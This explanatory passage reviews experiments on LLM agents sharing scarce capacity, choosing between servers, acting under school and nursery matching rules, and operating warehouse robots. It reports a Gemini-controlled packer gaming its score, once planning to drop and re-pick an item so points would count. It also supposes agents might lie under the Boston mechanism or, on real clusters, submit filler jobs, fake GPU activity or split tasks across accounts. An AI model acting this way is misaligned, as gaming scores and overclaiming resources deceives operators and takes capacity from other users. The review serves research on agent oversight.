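The finding that larger models do worse is also uncertain. The runs differed in personalities and the method of adding randomness as well as model size, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may have distorted the comparison. They tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

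Nearly half of their 154 agents requested the resource in about 85% of rounds and rarely got it. Another quarter made the opposite mistake, requesting it in only about 20% of rounds, and three of these went 100 rounds without getting it.

### A recovered server that nobody tries

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested much newer models on a related problem. Sixteen agents each have one job and aim to finish it within four rounds. Server A can process six jobs a round but is down for the first two rounds. Server B can process two jobs a round throughout. The agents all see a status report that is two rounds out of date, so the report still lists A as unavailable after A has recovered.

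The main experiment consisted of 288 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Later tests added GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The study compared different prompts and reports, with no human players.

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether agents would try A on their own by sending every job to B for the first two rounds and then letting the 12 remaining agents choose. When the prompt didn't mention that A might recover, agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. But with 12 agents competing for two places at B, each had only a one in six chance of getting a place, so trying A made sense for any agent that thought A was at least that likely to be working again.

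A 69-word description of how A could recover changed this, but only when the agents also got a more detailed status report that labelled the figures as delayed and said when each server was observed. With both, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried A. With the description and a compact report, only about 1% of each did.

The agents' caution left capacity idle, but nobody gained from it, so it was not hoarding or withholding. Believing an official report may have been reasonable. The remedy was better information. In the main experiment, when agents could also see how many requests had succeeded at each server, the description alone cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

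### Agents that follow each other

Once the agents knew that A was working, they crowded onto it. In another test, Ezaki and colleagues sent one job to A, where it succeeded, and showed the record of that success to the nine agents that still had jobs to finish. The number of jobs completed in the last round was then

smaller of (requests to A, 6) + smaller of (requests to B, 2).

When the prompt also described how A could recover, all nine Haiku agents chose A in all 24 trials, so B was unused and only six jobs were completed per trial. Eight would have been completed if seven agents had chosen A and two had chosen B. All five models left some capacity unused after a shared success.

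This wasn't gaming either, because it went against the agents' own interests. An agent whose eight rivals all chose A had a two in three chance of a place there, but would have been certain of one at B. The agents all had the same information and reached the same conclusion, and none allowed for the others doing the same.

A test in which neither server failed shows this even more clearly. When Luna agents could see the previous round's requests, all 12 groups behaved identically. All 16 agents in each group went to server A, which completed six jobs. The ten rejected agents all moved to server B, which completed two, and the remaining eight all returned to A. The two servers could have finished the work in two rounds, but it took four. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the request counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again and the jobs were finished sooner.

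Hiding information can also hurt performance. With one version of the prompt and report, Haiku missed 20% of its deadlines when it could see the counts and 74% when it couldn't, because the counts were its only evidence that A had recovered.

A better remedy is to give the agents different inputs. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. Sol and Gemini agents completed more jobs when the numbers within a group differed than when they were the same. The share of agents choosing each server hardly changed overall, but the agents in a group no longer all made the same choice at once. Mori and Johnson similarly suggest having a language model set the probability of making a request and a random draw decide each time whether to make it.

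### Rules that reward a false list

School places, nursery places and medical training posts are often allocated using people's rankings of what they want. Parents or graduates might soon leave the ranking to an AI agent. Whether they can benefit from submitting a false ranking depends on the allocation rule.

Suppose three parents, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each want a nursery place, and three nurseries, Oak, Elm and Ash, have one place each. Ana prefers Elm, then Oak, then Ash. Ben and Cleo prefer Oak, then Elm, then Ash. Oak gives priority to Ana, then Cleo, then Ben. Elm gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo.

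The Boston mechanism, which Boston's schools once used, fills as many places as it can with first choices and makes those places final. If everyone is honest, Ana gets Elm and Cleo gets Oak, which was also Ben's first choice. Ben's second-choice nursery, Elm, is already taken, even though Ben had the highest priority there, so Ben ends up with Ash. If Ben falsely ranks Elm first, Ben gets Elm and Ana gets Ash.

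Deferred acceptance removes this risk by keeping every place provisional until the end. Ana asks for Elm, and Ben and Cleo ask for Oak. Oak holds its place for Cleo and turns Ben away. Ben then asks for Elm, which drops Ana because Ben has priority there. Ana asks for Oak, which drops Cleo. Cleo asks for Elm, is turned down, and gets Ash. Ben gets Elm without lying, because Ben kept priority there despite asking for Oak first.

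| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | Elm (1st choice) | Ash (3rd) | Oak (1st) |
| Boston, Ben lists Elm first | Ash (3rd) | Elm (2nd) | Oak (1st) |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | Oak (2nd) | Elm (2nd) | Ash (3rd) |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, all honest | Elm (1st) | Oak (1st) | Ash (3rd) |

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only for the side that makes the proposals. Suppose Dan and Eve apply to two employers. Eve prefers employer X, which would rather have Dan, and Dan prefers employer Y, which would rather have Eve. If everyone is honest, both applicants get their first choice. But X can get Dan by pretending that Eve is unacceptable. Eve then applies to Y, Y drops Dan, and Dan goes to X.

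The table also shows a weakness of deferred acceptance. Ana and Ben would both prefer to swap places. Cleo's request for Oak caused this by pushing Ben out, even though Cleo then lost the place to Ana. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) cancels such fruitless requests, if the applicant consents, and runs the process again. Ana and Ben then get their first choices and Cleo is no worse off. But Cleo has to accept that Ben holds a place at Oak despite having lower priority there. EADA is also not strategy-proof, so applicants can sometimes get a better place by submitting a false list.

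### Do agents tell the truth?

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested several central matching rules on LLM agents that acted for people in a labour market, high-school admissions and the allocation of nursery places. It compared these rules with a market in which the agents negotiated freely. The central rules generally produced matches that were more efficient and also more stable, meaning that fewer participants on opposite sides would have preferred each other to the matches they got.

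Hoshino and colleagues also found that the agents reported their true preferences at substantially higher rates than human subjects had in comparable experiments, under both deferred acceptance and EADA. People often lie even when a rule gives them no reason to, as the retailers in the laboratory games did under the uniform rule. They may not realize that honesty is their best strategy, or they may not trust the rule.

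But the agents' honesty did not closely track their incentive to be honest. Hoshino and colleagues also tested top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule that lets participants trade their priorities. In the example, Ana has the highest priority at Oak and Ben has it at Elm, so they would swap priorities. Agents were not always more truthful under this rule than under EADA, even though EADA leaves some room for profitable lies.

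The agents may have been honest because they did not work out whether lying would help them. They may have reported their preferences because the task seemed to ask for them, or repeated advice from their training data about well-known rules. If so, a prompt that told them to get the best place by any means might lead them to lie, especially under a rule like the Boston mechanism, where Ben's lie is easy to find. The drones had a simple reason to misreport, and more than half of their reports were false.

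### Agents that pursue the score

A single agent with no competitors can also game a proxy if its instructions or training reward a measured score. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one warehouse robot fetches items and a faster one packs them. Each earns 10 points per completed operation and loses 0.1 points for each idle second. The packer often has nothing to do, and nothing prevents it from fetching items itself.

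The packer left its assigned role in nine of ten runs when Gemini 2.5 Flash controlled it, and in none when GPT-4o mini did. In one example, the GPT-4o mini packer waited until its score had fallen to −18.8. In one run, the Gemini packer planned to fetch an item, put it down in the transfer zone and pick it up again so that the points would count. It was clearly responding to the score, but it may still have helped the warehouse by getting orders out sooner. Huang and colleagues counted departures from the role but did not measure whether they slowed the work.

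### From simulations to real clusters

In all these experiments, the agents could only name a number, choose a server, report a value or rank a list. On a real cluster, an agent could also submit filler jobs, run a trivial calculation so that an idle GPU looks busy, split one task among several accounts or keep resubmitting a request until it succeeds. The experiments didn't offer these options, so they can't show whether agents would use them.

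The groups were also small, with 3 to 16 agents in the capacity games, and the games lasted at most 100 rounds. A larger group could be easier or harder to coordinate. If many companies used the same model, thousands of agents might move from one server to another together, as the Luna agents did. A mixture of models, each with different users and information, might spread out without help.

Researchers also wrote the objectives. Prompting an agent to put its own quality first, or to expect plenty of capacity, produces much of the behaviour that the experiment then measures. A company might instruct its agents to finish a job by Friday and stay within a budget. The deadline would encourage large requests, but the budget would discourage them, as having to pay for surplus stock discourages a shop from over-ordering.

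Operators of real clusters could test for overclaiming as they would for hoarded GPUs, by checking in their own records whether the gap between what agents request and what they use widens when the queue grows. They could also show randomly chosen agents different information about the queue, which would help show whether the gap widens because agents are responding to scarcity or because their work has changed.
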